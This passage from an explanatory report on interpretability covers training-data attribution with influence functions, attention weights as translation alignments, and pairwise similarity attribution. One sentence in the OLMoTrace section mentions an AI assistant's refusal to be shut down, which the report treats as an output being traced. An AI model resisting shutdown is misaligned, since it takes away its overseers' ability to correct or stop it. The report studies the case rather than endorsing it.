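| Answer to a factual question (top 500) | 55% of questions | 30% of questions |
| Answer to a reasoning question (top 500) | 7.4% of questions | None |
| Formula or code for a slope (top 100) | 16 of 20 slope questions | 20 of 20 slope questions |

An answer's absence from the top 500 documents means little if the answer was not in the 5 million documents at all. In a random part of the sample, Ruis and colleagues searched documents outside the top 500 and found individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, but a full answer for only one. They found three steps for the slope and equation questions combined. The comparison with factual questions is therefore reasonable for arithmetic but weak for the other two tasks. The slope formulas are more persuasive evidence because they show what was influential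 rather than what was absent.

Individual documents usually had less influence per nat on reasoning questions than on factual ones, and their influence varied less from question to question, especially in the larger model. Ruis and colleagues read this as a sign that the models draw on a broader set of documents when they reason. But in the larger model, the top documents held a bigger share of the total influence for reasoning questions than for factual ones, which suggests the opposite. The researchers say this result may be noise, and report that the top document for the most extreme question was unrelated to that question.

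Code was over-represented among the most influential documents for reasoning. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were ten times as common there as in the training data, and other code was twice as common. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made the answers less likely, so the finding doesn't justify training on more of it.

The evidence that the models apply procedures and do not retrieve answers has limits. Ruis and colleagues could not score the whole training set, and they acknowledge that the models might depend on rare documents the sample missed. They think this is unlikely for such simple sums, and the slope results support them. They also removed influential documents from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model and retrained it. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random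 or by gradient similarity. But this test covered only fine-tuning, and nobody has trained a Command R model without the documents about slopes.

A larger limitation is that identifying influential data doesn't show what the network computes. Knowing that a page of JavaScript for calculating slopes raised the probability of a correct answer doesn't reveal what the network does when given two points. It could have learned the formula, a set of partial shortcuts, or only the usual layout of such an answer. The analysis also excluded attention, where some of the computation probably happens. Ruis and colleagues describe their results as evidence, not proof, and claim only that reasoning without retrieval appears possible in principle. The results support that claim well for these tasks, but the paper's title makes a stronger one.

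### A different question from retraining

The derivation assumes that training has reached a single minimum of the loss. Large networks usually have many equally good parameter settings, so the Hessian may have no inverse, and developers stop training early to save money and avoid overfitting. In the early 2020s, several groups found that, in deep networks, influence functions poorly predicted the effect of removing training data. Grosse and colleagues cite Basu and colleagues (2021), who called the estimates fragile.

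Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, proposed a different reading of the numbers. As Grosse and colleagues summarise the argument, they separated the error into five sources and found that three of them dominated, all consequences of having many minima or of stopping early. They then identified a problem that influence functions do approximate well. Start from the finished parameters θ₀ and minimise

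(1/n) Σᵢ D(new outputᵢ, old outputᵢ) + εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

D measures how far an output has moved. With squared error, it is half the squared difference between the old and new outputs. The last term keeps the parameters near their current values, and λ sets how strongly. The solution is the current network, adjusted without retraining from scratch to fit z slightly better or worse while changing its other outputs and its parameters as little as possible.

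This gives the scores a clear meaning for networks that never reached a minimum, and it changes what counts as a fair test of them. Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against solutions of the adjusted problem, not against retraining. It did about as well as the older step-by-step method with much less computation, and better than comparing gradients without curvature. They did not test how well the adjusted problem reflects real training, and they expected it to miss large reorganisations of a network's representations.

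Someone deciding whether to delete a document, or whom to pay for it, usually needs to know how the model would differ if it were trained without that document. Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly, but two training runs on identical data also differ, because the order of the examples and the starting values are random. That difference can be larger than the effect of one document. Redundant documents are also a problem. If 100 pages state that Paris is the capital of France, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each page has an effect near zero even though the model learned the fact from the 100 together.

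### Tests against retrained models

Influence functions have had mixed results at best with language models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that they performed poorly in most tests. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian and uncertainty over whether fine-tuning had converged. They also gave a more basic reason, which is that a change in the parameters does not always produce a corresponding change in behaviour, so even a perfect estimate of how the parameters would move might not help.

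Sindlinger and colleagues designed a cleaner test for pretraining. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with every sentence that had a certain property removed, such as every sentence with a reflexive like "himself". They kept only the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not. The removed sentences, as a group, were demonstrably responsible for the first model's success on these, so the researchers tested whether influence functions would rank them highly.

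The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and were trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. The experiments paired each correct test sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself", and ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. They compared three approximations. GradSim compares gradients and ignores curvature. K-FAC is EK-FAC without the final correction. TrackStar corrects the gradients for how they vary together across the data. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula that matches words without using the model.

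| Property | Share of the top 10 with the property, best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 86% | Lower |
| Word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negative | Up to 51% | Equal for questions, lower for negatives |
| Reflexives | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, model trained on a public-domain collection | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% | Lower |

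K-FAC was best on all the grammatical properties, TrackStar was best on facts, and GradSim was consistently the weakest. BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives, presumably because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the word "himself". It did poorly on facts for a similar reason, since the two sentences differ only in the country and BM25 therefore searches for the country. It improved a lot when it ranked by the correct sentence alone.

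A low percentage doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. Most of the other grammatical examples in K-FAC's top ten were related to the property. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", and it stays in the training data when the reflexives are removed. The results for facts were harder to defend. In the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the top sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, for example Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one. Fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top sentences, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to a step that scales every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

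Facts were also hard to remove. Without the supporting sentences, accuracy on facts that the training text covered fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% in one model and from 20.5% to 17.3% in the other. The models were small, and each was trained once. The ranking used pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, which a user investigating an ordinary output would not have. For reflexives and negatives, it worked well only when it included the incorrect sentence in each pair.

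*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that influence scores often correspond only weakly to what happens when developers delete or reweight data. It therefore compares deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples, selected by influence functions, during fine-tuning. Influence functions estimate the effect of changing an example's weight, so even a large effect from rewriting it would not confirm the original estimate.

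### TrackStar, MAGIC and Bayesian influence functions

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025) introduced TrackStar and used it to search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but worse at finding passages that make the model more likely to produce it. This difference helps explain the table's results on facts, because a page can make "Paris" a more likely answer without mentioning France. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models and datasets grew.

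The other recent methods try to fix the derivation. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), drops the assumption that training reached a minimum. It works backwards through every step of the training run and computes how the final output would respond to a small change in each example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom describe its predictions of the effect of removing data as nearly optimal. The calculation applies to a single run with fixed random choices and has to be repeated for each output. Sindlinger and colleagues left MAGIC out of their comparison because it scales poorly to many outputs.

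Bayesian influence functions (Kreer and colleagues, 2025) avoid inverting the Hessian by randomly sampling parameter settings close to the trained ones and recording a training example's loss and the model's output at each. If the output tends to be high when the example's loss is low, the example supports the output. The result equals the classical formula when the loss is quadratic and the output is linear in the parameters, but the sampling also works when the Hessian has no inverse. Kreer and colleagues report state-of-the-art predictions of the results of retraining experiments.

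In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) briefly train the finished model to make its own output more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure how the loss on each training text changes. For a single very small step, this change is proportional to the similarity between the output's gradient and the training text's gradient, which is what GradSim measures, so any advantage over GradSim must come from taking larger steps. They report better results than earlier methods on influence measures.

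These methods have no agreed ranking because their developers tested them on different models with different measures. It is also unclear how much correcting for curvature helps. Sindlinger and colleagues cite one fine-tuning comparison where K-FAC tracked the effect of removing data better than TrackStar did, and another comparison where EK-FAC often did no better than ignoring curvature. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one family of methods can give an incomplete view of data influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. This is a danger if courts or companies use such scores to decide who gets paid for training data.

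### Finding matching text

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids these disputes because it only finds matching text and does not estimate how training examples influenced a reply. It searches trillions of training tokens in seconds for long passages that appear word for word in a reply from one of the institute's OLMo models. Anyone can check a match by reading it. The institute can offer this tool because, unlike most developers of leading models, it publishes its training data.

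A match shows that the model could have seen a phrase. OLMoTrace does not claim that the matching document caused the reply, and removing the document might change nothing if the phrase is common or the model could have composed it anyway. The tool also would not find the story of the man in the desert, which shares almost no wording with the assistant's refusal to be shut down. It works well for checking whether a model has repeated a source. Only influence methods try to estimate whether the model would have written the same thing without that source, and testing the estimate requires retraining.

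## Word alignments in machine translation

A translation network with attention computes weights that align each word it produces with the words of the source sentence. These weights don't explain the translation by themselves, because each is only one factor in one step of the calculation, and the rest of the network determines how much that step affects the output.

### A learned soft alignment

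Early neural translation systems consisted of two recurrent networks. An encoder compressed the source sentence into one vector, and a decoder generated the translation from it one word at a time. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that a vector of fixed size was a bottleneck for long sentences. In their system, the encoder keeps a vector hⱼ for every source word, and the decoder computes a new weighted sum of these vectors for every word it produces.

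Just before word *i*, the decoder has a hidden state sᵢ₋₁. A small network *a* compares this state with each source vector and gives the pair a score *e*. A softmax turns the scores into weights α, and the weights give the sum *c*:

eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The decoder chooses the next word using the context vector cᵢ, its own state and the previous word. All the parts train together on pairs of sentences, so nobody has to mark which words correspond.

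Suppose the network translates "the black dog" into "le chien noir". When it is about to produce "chien", the scores are 0 for "the", 1 for "black" and 2 for "dog". Their exponentials are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. If the three source vectors were the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weighted sum would be 0.09 + 0.48 + 2.01 = 2.58. Similar scores for the other two words would give this alignment:

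| | the | black | dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| le | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| chien | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| noir | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Bahdanau and colleagues called this a soft alignment. In a hard alignment, two words are either linked or not. They argued that soft alignment suits translation better. English "the" can become *le*, *la*, *les* or *l'*, depending on the word that follows, and their network attended to both "the" and "man" when it translated "the man" as "l'homme". The network also handled changes in word order. For "European Economic Area", its attention jumped ahead to "Area" to produce "zone", then moved back one word at a time.

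Attention greatly improved the translations. In translating English to French, the network with attention scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, while a similar network without attention scored 17.82. On sentences of 50 words or more, the scores of the network with attention stayed about as high, while the other network's dropped sharply.

Like BLADE's word scores, the weights apply to vectors that mix information from several words. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions, so some of what the vector for "dog" contributes to "chien" may come from "the" or "black".

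### Comparing attention with human alignments

Researchers usually judge an alignment by comparing it with links that people have marked. They first link each translated word to the source word with the highest weight. The standard measure, the alignment error rate (AER) of Franz Och and Hermann Ney, lets annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. If A is the set of links from the network, S the sure links, and P the sure and possible links together, then

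AER = 1 − (|A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P|) / (|A| + |S|)

A lower error rate is better. The table above links "le" to "the", "chien" to "dog" and "noir" to "black". If annotators marked those three links as sure, its error rate would be 0. If "noir" instead had its highest weight on "dog", two of the three links would be right, and the rate would be 1 − (2 + 2)/(3 + 3) = 33%. If the annotators had also accepted "noir"–"dog" as a possible link, the rate would fall to 1 − (2 + 3)/6 = 17%.

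Attention often departs from conventional alignments. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) compares attention with links from fast-align, a standard word aligner, and concludes that attention arguably does not play the role that alignment played in older statistical systems. *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017) examines whether such departures are errors or desirable behaviour, using examples such as the words "will" and "come". When "the man" is translated as "l'homme", attending to "man" while translating "the" is desirable because the network needs the noun to choose the right article.

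Like BLADE's agreement with annotators, the error rate therefore measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Nine terms in an alignment score

Attention weights show which input words the network attended to, but not how it selected them. Aitken, Cao and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Understanding How Encoder-Decoder Architectures Attend* by splitting the vectors used to compute each attention score. They used simplified networks in which the score is the inner product of a decoder state and an encoder state. One type was recurrent with attention. The other had attention but no recurrence, and received each word's position as part of its input, as transformers do.

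They write each state as the sum of three parts:

- The position part is the average state at that position over many sentences.
- The word part is what remains after subtracting the position part, averaged over all occurrences of the word.
- The remainder is whatever is left, such as the effect of neighbouring words.

In the decoder, the relevant word is the one it has just produced. Since each state has three parts, their inner product has nine terms. For example, suppose the decoder's parts are (3, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), and the encoder's are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0):

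| | Encoder position | Encoder word | Encoder remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder position | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Decoder word | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Decoder remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The terms sum to 8, which is also the inner product of the full states, (3, 0.5) and (2.5, 1). The two position parts together supply 6 of the 8.

Aitken and colleagues started with a task that replaces each letter with its place in the alphabet, so that B, A, C becomes 2, 1, 3. In both types of network, the term for the two position parts accounted for almost all of the score. At the third step, the decoder attended to the third letter, regardless of which letter it was. The letter's identity affected only the output, through its word part, which pointed in the same direction as the output weights for the correct number. The network had learned to select a letter by position and then translate it. When the numbers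 had to be in reverse order, it learned the same solution with one set of position parts reversed.

The terms that mattered changed with the task:

| Task | Main terms in the score |
|---|---|
| Letters to numbers, in either order | Position with position |
| Sorting letters alphabetically | Decoder remainder with encoder word |
| Commands to actions | Position with position (over 77%) |
| English to French | No term dominates |

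In sorting, the right source position depends on which letters are present, so an average position is useless. In the command task, "run left" becomes LTURN RUN and "run twice" becomes RUN RUN, so the order is mostly regular, with local exceptions. Adding the terms that pair the decoder's position with the encoder's word and remainder brought the total to over 87% of the highest scores.

The two types of network handled "twice" differently. The recurrent network carried the verb forward, so its encoder state for "twice" after "run" resembled its state for "run", and it processed "run twice" much like "run run". The network without recurrence could not carry the verb forward. Its vector for "twice" had a negative inner product with the decoder's positional component, which lowered the score of "twice" below that of the preceding word, so the decoder attended to "run" again. Both networks produced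 the second RUN, but from different source positions. An alignment therefore depends partly on where the encoder stores information, not only on which word is relevant.

For English to French, position was still the largest term in the recurrent network early in the sentence, before word positions in the two languages diverged. The French sentences were about 20% longer, and the position parts in both networks adjusted for this by favouring earlier source words as the sentence went on. The dictionary was also still present, with the output weights for *la*, *le* and *les* all matching the word part for "the" more closely than any other.

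The rest of the process is less clear. In the command task, subtracting the position part removed 90% of the variation among a word's encoder states in the recurrent network and 95% in the other network. In translation, it removed only 8% and 25%. The word part is the same for every occurrence of a word, so nearly all the other variation is in the remainder, which the method does not explain.

A term's share of the score can also misrepresent its effect on the weights, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the output of a softmax. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 give weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and so do scores of 6, 7 and 8. A position term that equalled 6 for every source word would therefore make up most of each score without affecting the weights. Aitken and colleagues rule this out for the letters, because a softmax of the position terms alone nearly reproduces the alignment.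 For the commands, the position terms alone give a roughly diagonal table, so they clearly matter, but the 77% does not measure how much. The networks were also far simpler than transformers, with only one attention step, and the translation task used sentences of at most 15 words.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Attention multiplies each weight by a vector, so a word's effect also depends on the vector's length. A weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5. The second word contributes more than five times as much as the first, but ranking the words by weight alone would put the first word ahead.

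In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length ‖α f(x)‖, where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the source vector after the transformations applied in the attention step. Earlier studies had found that BERT gives very large weights to full stops, commas and the special markers between passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the f(x) vectors for these tokens tended to be short, so the tokens contributed little. For the marker that separates passages, the weight and the length of f(x) had a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports an earlier suggestion that BERT attends to the marker when there is no useful information to collect.

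BERT also seems to play down common words by giving them shorter vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between rarity and weight was only 0.06.

Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a transformer to translate German into English and compared its word links with human ones. They found that a row of the alignment table can refer to either the word the decoder has just read in or the word it is about to produce. For example, when the decoder is about to produce "student", it has just read in "a". Its early layers attended to German *ein* ("a"), and its later layers attended to *Schüler* ("student"). They therefore computed the error rate both ways, averaging over five training runs.

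| Links compared with | Layer | AER, weights | AER, weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word about to come out | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Word about to come out | Mean of all layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Word just read in | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |
| Word just read in | Mean of all layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |

The dedicated word aligners fast-align and GIZA++ scored 28.4 and 21.0 on this task. So the corrected attention was competitive with one of them, even though the network had learned only to translate.

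The length correction lowered the best layer's error rate by 6.3 points in one case and 4.8 in the other. Matching the rows to the word just read, without any correction, lowered it by 17.9 points. Much of attention's apparent failure to align words came from comparing its links with the wrong word.

Choosing the best layer normally requires human alignments. For the word the decoder had just read, the layer with the largest average contributions happened to be the best, so a researcher could have found it without human alignments. For the word it was about to produce, the same rule chose a layer with an error rate of 83.0, and Kobayashi and colleagues left the explanation to future work.

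Vector lengths also don't capture direction. Suppose three source words contribute the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), whose lengths are 3, 3 and 1. The two longest cancel out, so the sum is (0, 1), the contribution of the word with the shortest vector.

### Source and prefix

The alignment table covers only the source sentence, but the decoder also depends on the prefix, the words it has already produced. Researchers had suspected that hallucinations, fluent translations that have little to do with the source, arise when the decoder relies too heavily on the prefix.

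*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) measures how much a translation model relies on the source sentence and how much on the target prefix. It uses a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that gives each source word and prefix word a share of the most likely word's logit. The shares sum to 1, so if the source words get 0.7 in total, the prefix gets 0.3.

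In an English–French transformer, the source sentence's share of the prediction fell as the translation went on and dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. This is expected, because a longer prefix determines more of what must come next. When Voita and colleagues replaced the prefix with the start of an unrelated French sentence, the source's share dropped sharply, even when the prefix was only one token long.

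They traced part of this weakness to training. Networks are normally trained only on correct prefixes, so they don't learn to recover from bad ones. Minimum risk training scores a network on translations it generates, and when the prefix was random, the source's share was largest in networks trained this way. Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training also raised the source's share. So did using more training data, which concentrated the contributions on fewer source words.

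The source's share also changed during training. It first fell, then rose, and then changed only slowly. *Unveiling the Role of Pretraining in Direct Speech Translation* (2024), which tracks source contributions in speech translation, describes earlier work that interprets the initial fall as a stage in which the network mainly learns to write the target language.

These shares depend on the propagation rule. Voita and colleagues counted only positive contributions, because maps that also used negative ones did not look reasonable to them. Suppose two source words contribute 6 and −4 to a unit and a prefix word contributes 2. Counting only the positive contributions gives the source 6/8, or 75%. Including the negative one gives the source and the prefix 2/4 each, or 50%. Comparisons between networks under the same rule are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

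Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, took a different route with a method called ALTI+. At each attention step, it splits the output vector into the vectors that were added together, then measures how close each one is to the total. With output *y* and parts *t*ⱼ, the contribution of part *j* is proportional to

max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − tⱼ‖₁)

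where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For the parts (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1), the total is (0, 1) and the distances from it are 4, 4 and 0. The first two parts therefore get 0 and the third gets everything. This handles the cancellation that lengths miss, but it still does not measure the effect of removal, since taking away the first part would change the output to (−3, 1).

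To combine layers, ALTI+ multiplies the contributions along each path from an input word to the final vector, then adds the products. If a word contributes 0.6 to the vector at its own position and 0.2 to its neighbour's, and those vectors contribute 0.5 and 0.3 to a vector in the next layer, the word's total contribution is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.36. ALTI+ also tracks the decoder's residual connection, which carries information about the prefix past the attention step.

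In a German–English transformer, ALTI+ attributed 41% of the encoder's final vector at each position to the word at that position. In a multilingual network, the figure was a little over 47%. So more than half of a typical vector that the decoder attends to comes from other words.

The contributions at a single attention step gave an alignment error rate of 38.8, compared with 47.7 for the raw weights and 41.4 for the lengths. Ferrando and colleagues compared each row with the word the model was about to produce, which is why their error rates are higher than the 25.0 that Kobayashi and colleagues reached.

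Ferrando and colleagues also clarified why the raw weights align so badly. Much of the weight goes to the marker at the end of the source sentence. *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (2021) had already reported that the vectors for this marker and the final punctuation mark have almost no length, and that their weights tend to rise when the next word is one that depends mainly on the prefix, such as a particle or the end of a word. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more weight the marker received, the more the decoder's output came from the prefix, with a high correlation in almost every layer. The network seems to use the marker to avoid drawing on the source sentence. An annotator would count those links as errors, although they accurately reflect what the network is doing.

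Ferrando and colleagues then provoked hallucinations by inserting an unknown-word token into the prefix. They counted a case as a hallucination if the original translation had scored at least 20 on BLEU and the new one scored at most 3. The network made little use of the source in these cases, which agrees with the result for random prefixes. But the researchers altered the prefix in both experiments, so neither shows how well a low source share would identify hallucinations that occur naturally.

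The source's share was also much lower when the multilingual network translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa, which have little training data, than in the other direction. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the network processes a prefix in such a language somewhat like a corrupted one, though they say this needs more research. ALTI+ stops at the last vector, before the output layer, so it can show that "Williams" depended on the preceding "Mr.", but not why the network gave "Williams" a higher probability than another name.

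### Does attention explain a prediction?

Outside translation, people often presented attention weights as explanations, for example by highlighting the words with the most weight in a film review. Jain and Wallace argued in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) that the weights largely fail to explain predictions. They reasoned that weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

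They compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of removing each word, and often found no correlation. They then shuffled the weights of trained networks and recorded how much the outputs changed. They also searched for weights that gave almost the same output but differed as much as possible from the originals. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), many such alternatives existed.

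If two words both have the vector (1, 2), weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same weighted sum as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Recurrent encoders tend to spread information between neighbouring words, so nearly identical vectors are likely.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a proper test must include the whole model. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each input, ignoring the parameters that compute them, so a trained network might not produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete networks to give the same predictions as the original but with different attention. They also tested attention weights by using them in a much simpler network. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the adversarial weights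 were less reliable than normally learned ones.

The answer may also depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training such adversarial networks did not produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Attention weights may matter more for these tasks, or the training procedure may have failed.

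Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction does not determine the attention weights, so many different highlightings of a review are compatible with the same output. This does not show that the network ignored the weights it had. Their comparison of attention with gradients and word removal is weaker evidence, because those methods answer different questions and often disagree with each other. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights can carry information that substitute weights lack, but they did not show that a weight measures how much a word mattered.

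Other experiments suggest that attention weights are more informative when multiplied by their gradients. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of importance until the decision flipped. Weights multiplied by their gradients ranked the words better than weights alone. This fits the results on vector length, since the gradient reflects how the rest of the network uses the attended vector. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides of the original dispute relied mainly on experiments, and approaches the question mathematically instead.

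### Alignments in speech systems and language models

Attention weights remain useful as alignments in speech recognition and speech translation, where developers use them to estimate when a speaker said each word. *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models* (Papi, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) compared these weights with maps from feature-attribution methods, across models of several sizes, some of them multilingual. The weights agreed moderately with the maps, and agreed better when combined across many heads and layers, but they captured only about 50% of the input's relevance.

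Some of that gap arises because the encoder mixes information between positions before the decoder attends to them. Papi and colleagues also compared the weights with attributions for the encoder's output, where this mixing no longer matters, but the weights still captured only 52–75% at best. These percentages are approximate measures of how much attention explains, because they measure agreement with another attribution method that has its own errors.

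Large language models that translate usually have no separate encoder. The instructions, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and each attention head divides its weight across the whole sequence. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three kinds of heads among those that matter most for translating between Chinese and English. Source heads attend mainly to the source words, indicator heads attend to cues such as the name of the target language, and positional heads spread their attention evenly. Switching off these heads makes the translation significantly worse, which is stronger evidence that the network uses them than a plausible attention map would be.

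*AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses attention heads that align words for simultaneous translation, where a system starts translating before the speaker has finished. It uses Gemma, Google's family of open language models. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini first marks which words correspond in a set of translated sentences. The developers then score each Gemma head by how often the source token it attends to most is the right one, and keep the best eight heads for each language pair. Most of these heads are in a limited group of late layers. During translation, the system drafts some words and uses the heads' attention to the source to decide which to accept.

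Even these heads place little of their weight on the source. In 78 test cases, on average 9% of the weight for drafted words went to source tokens the system could access and 8% to source tokens it could not. Another 81% went to other parts of the prompt, including the instructions and the translation so far. For words the system accepted, the share on inaccessible source tokens fell to 1%, so the policy does hold back words that depend on speech the system cannot yet use.

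The developers selected these heads because they resembled an alignment, so the resemblance is not independent evidence of how Gemma translates. The 81% is also hard to interpret. It may include positions with short vectors that contribute almost nothing, like the separators in BERT, or it may reflect real dependence on the prefix. This ambiguity doesn't matter for the system, which only has to determine when to output a word, but anyone explaining why Gemma produced that word would have to resolve it.

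## Explaining the similarity of two inputs by matching their parts

Methods that trace a prediction to stored examples can show that a network treats two inputs as alike, but not what the inputs have in common. If a representer sum attributes a large share of a logit to a training photo, the user still has to guess which parts of that photo match the input photo. Pairwise attribution shows which parts contribute to the similarity by splitting the similarity score over pairs of parts, one from each input.

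### An exact split over word pairs

The split is exact for a network that represents each text as the average of its word vectors and measures similarity by the inner product. Suppose one text has the word vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 3). The averages are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so the similarity is 0.5 + 0.75 = 1.25. Multiplying out the two averages gives one inner product for each pair of words, divided by 4:

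| | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.75 |

The row totals are attributions for the words of the first text, and the column totals for those of the second. The totals do not determine the matches. A table with 0 and 0.5 in the first row and 0.5 and 0.25 in the second would have the same totals, but its largest matches would be between different words.

As with other decompositions, a word's share of the sum can differ from the effect of removing the word. The pairs that include (2, 0) contribute 0.5, but deleting that word raises the similarity from 1.25 to 1.5. The similarity rises because the first text's average becomes (0, 1), which is closer in direction to the second text's average.

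Many systems use cosine similarity, which divides the inner product by the lengths of both vectors. Here the divisor is 1.77, so the similarity is 0.71 and the two matching pairs contribute 0.28 and 0.42. This split treats the divisor as a constant, as decomposition methods commonly do in normalisation layers. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for image transformers, also treats the divisor as a constant when it attributes the similarity between an image and its mirror image to the pixels of only one of them. The resulting map shows which pixels support the match, but not which parts of the other image they match.

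### Propagating relevance to pairs

Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, extended pairwise attribution to deep networks with a method called BiLRP. If the representation φ(x) contains *h* numbers, the similarity of two inputs is the sum of φₘ(x) · φₘ(x′) over those numbers. BiLRP uses LRP to split each number over the parts of its own input, multiplies the shares, and adds the products:

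Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ Rᵢ(φₘ, x) · Rⱼ(φₘ, x′)

For example, suppose two photos of birds have the representations (3, 1) and (2, −1), so their similarity is 6 − 1 = 5. In the first photo, the eye contributes (2, 0) and the beak (1, 1). In the second, the eye contributes (2, 0) and the beak (0, −1). The two eyes contribute 4 to the similarity, the first beak and second eye contribute 2, the two beaks contribute −1, and the first eye and second beak contribute 0.

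Tracking every pair of neurons through every layer would take too much computation, but this formula needs only 2*h* ordinary backward passes. Eberle and colleagues also compressed large representations to 100 numbers. The pairs' scores add up exactly to the similarity only in ReLU networks without biases.

BiLRP still needs a rule for dividing relevance at each layer. Eberle and colleagues multiply positive weights by 1 + γ before the division. If two inputs contribute 6 and −4 to a unit with relevance 1, γ = 0 gives them 3 and −2, while γ = 0.5 gives them 9/5 = 1.8 and −4/5 = −0.8.

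They tested this rule on a network trained to count the matches between two sequences of six digits, where they knew the correct pairs. With γ = 0.09, BiLRP came closer to those pairs than three simpler methods did. One of these, equivalent to BiLRP with γ = 0, produced more spurious negative pairs. The test shows that BiLRP can recover the rule behind a network's outputs, though not necessarily how the network computed them.

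### Matches on unintended features

Eberle and colleagues then applied BiLRP to VGG-16, a standard image classifier. Some matches were sensible, such as the eyes of two birds or the fronts of two planes. Others would surprise a user. In one pair of photos, the similarity came from a small white calf rather than the large animals in the foreground.

They also examined whether the network represents a moving person consistently. They divided the average similarity of nearby video frames by the average over all pairs of frames, and this ratio rose from 2.3 in an early layer to 4.0 in the last layer before the classifier. But in a clip of a soccer player taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity came from the motionless corner flag. In a golf clip, it came partly from a small red object in the grass. The ratio therefore probably overstates how well the network handles movement.

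In another case, an explanation showed that the last layer matched faces mainly by a few features, such as the eyes or nose, while a middle layer used more of the face. If the last layer had lost information about the rest of the face, a classifier trained on it should identify people less well than one trained on the middle layer. In a test on one dataset, the classifier trained on the last layer was right 19% of the time, compared with 62% for the one trained on the middle layer.

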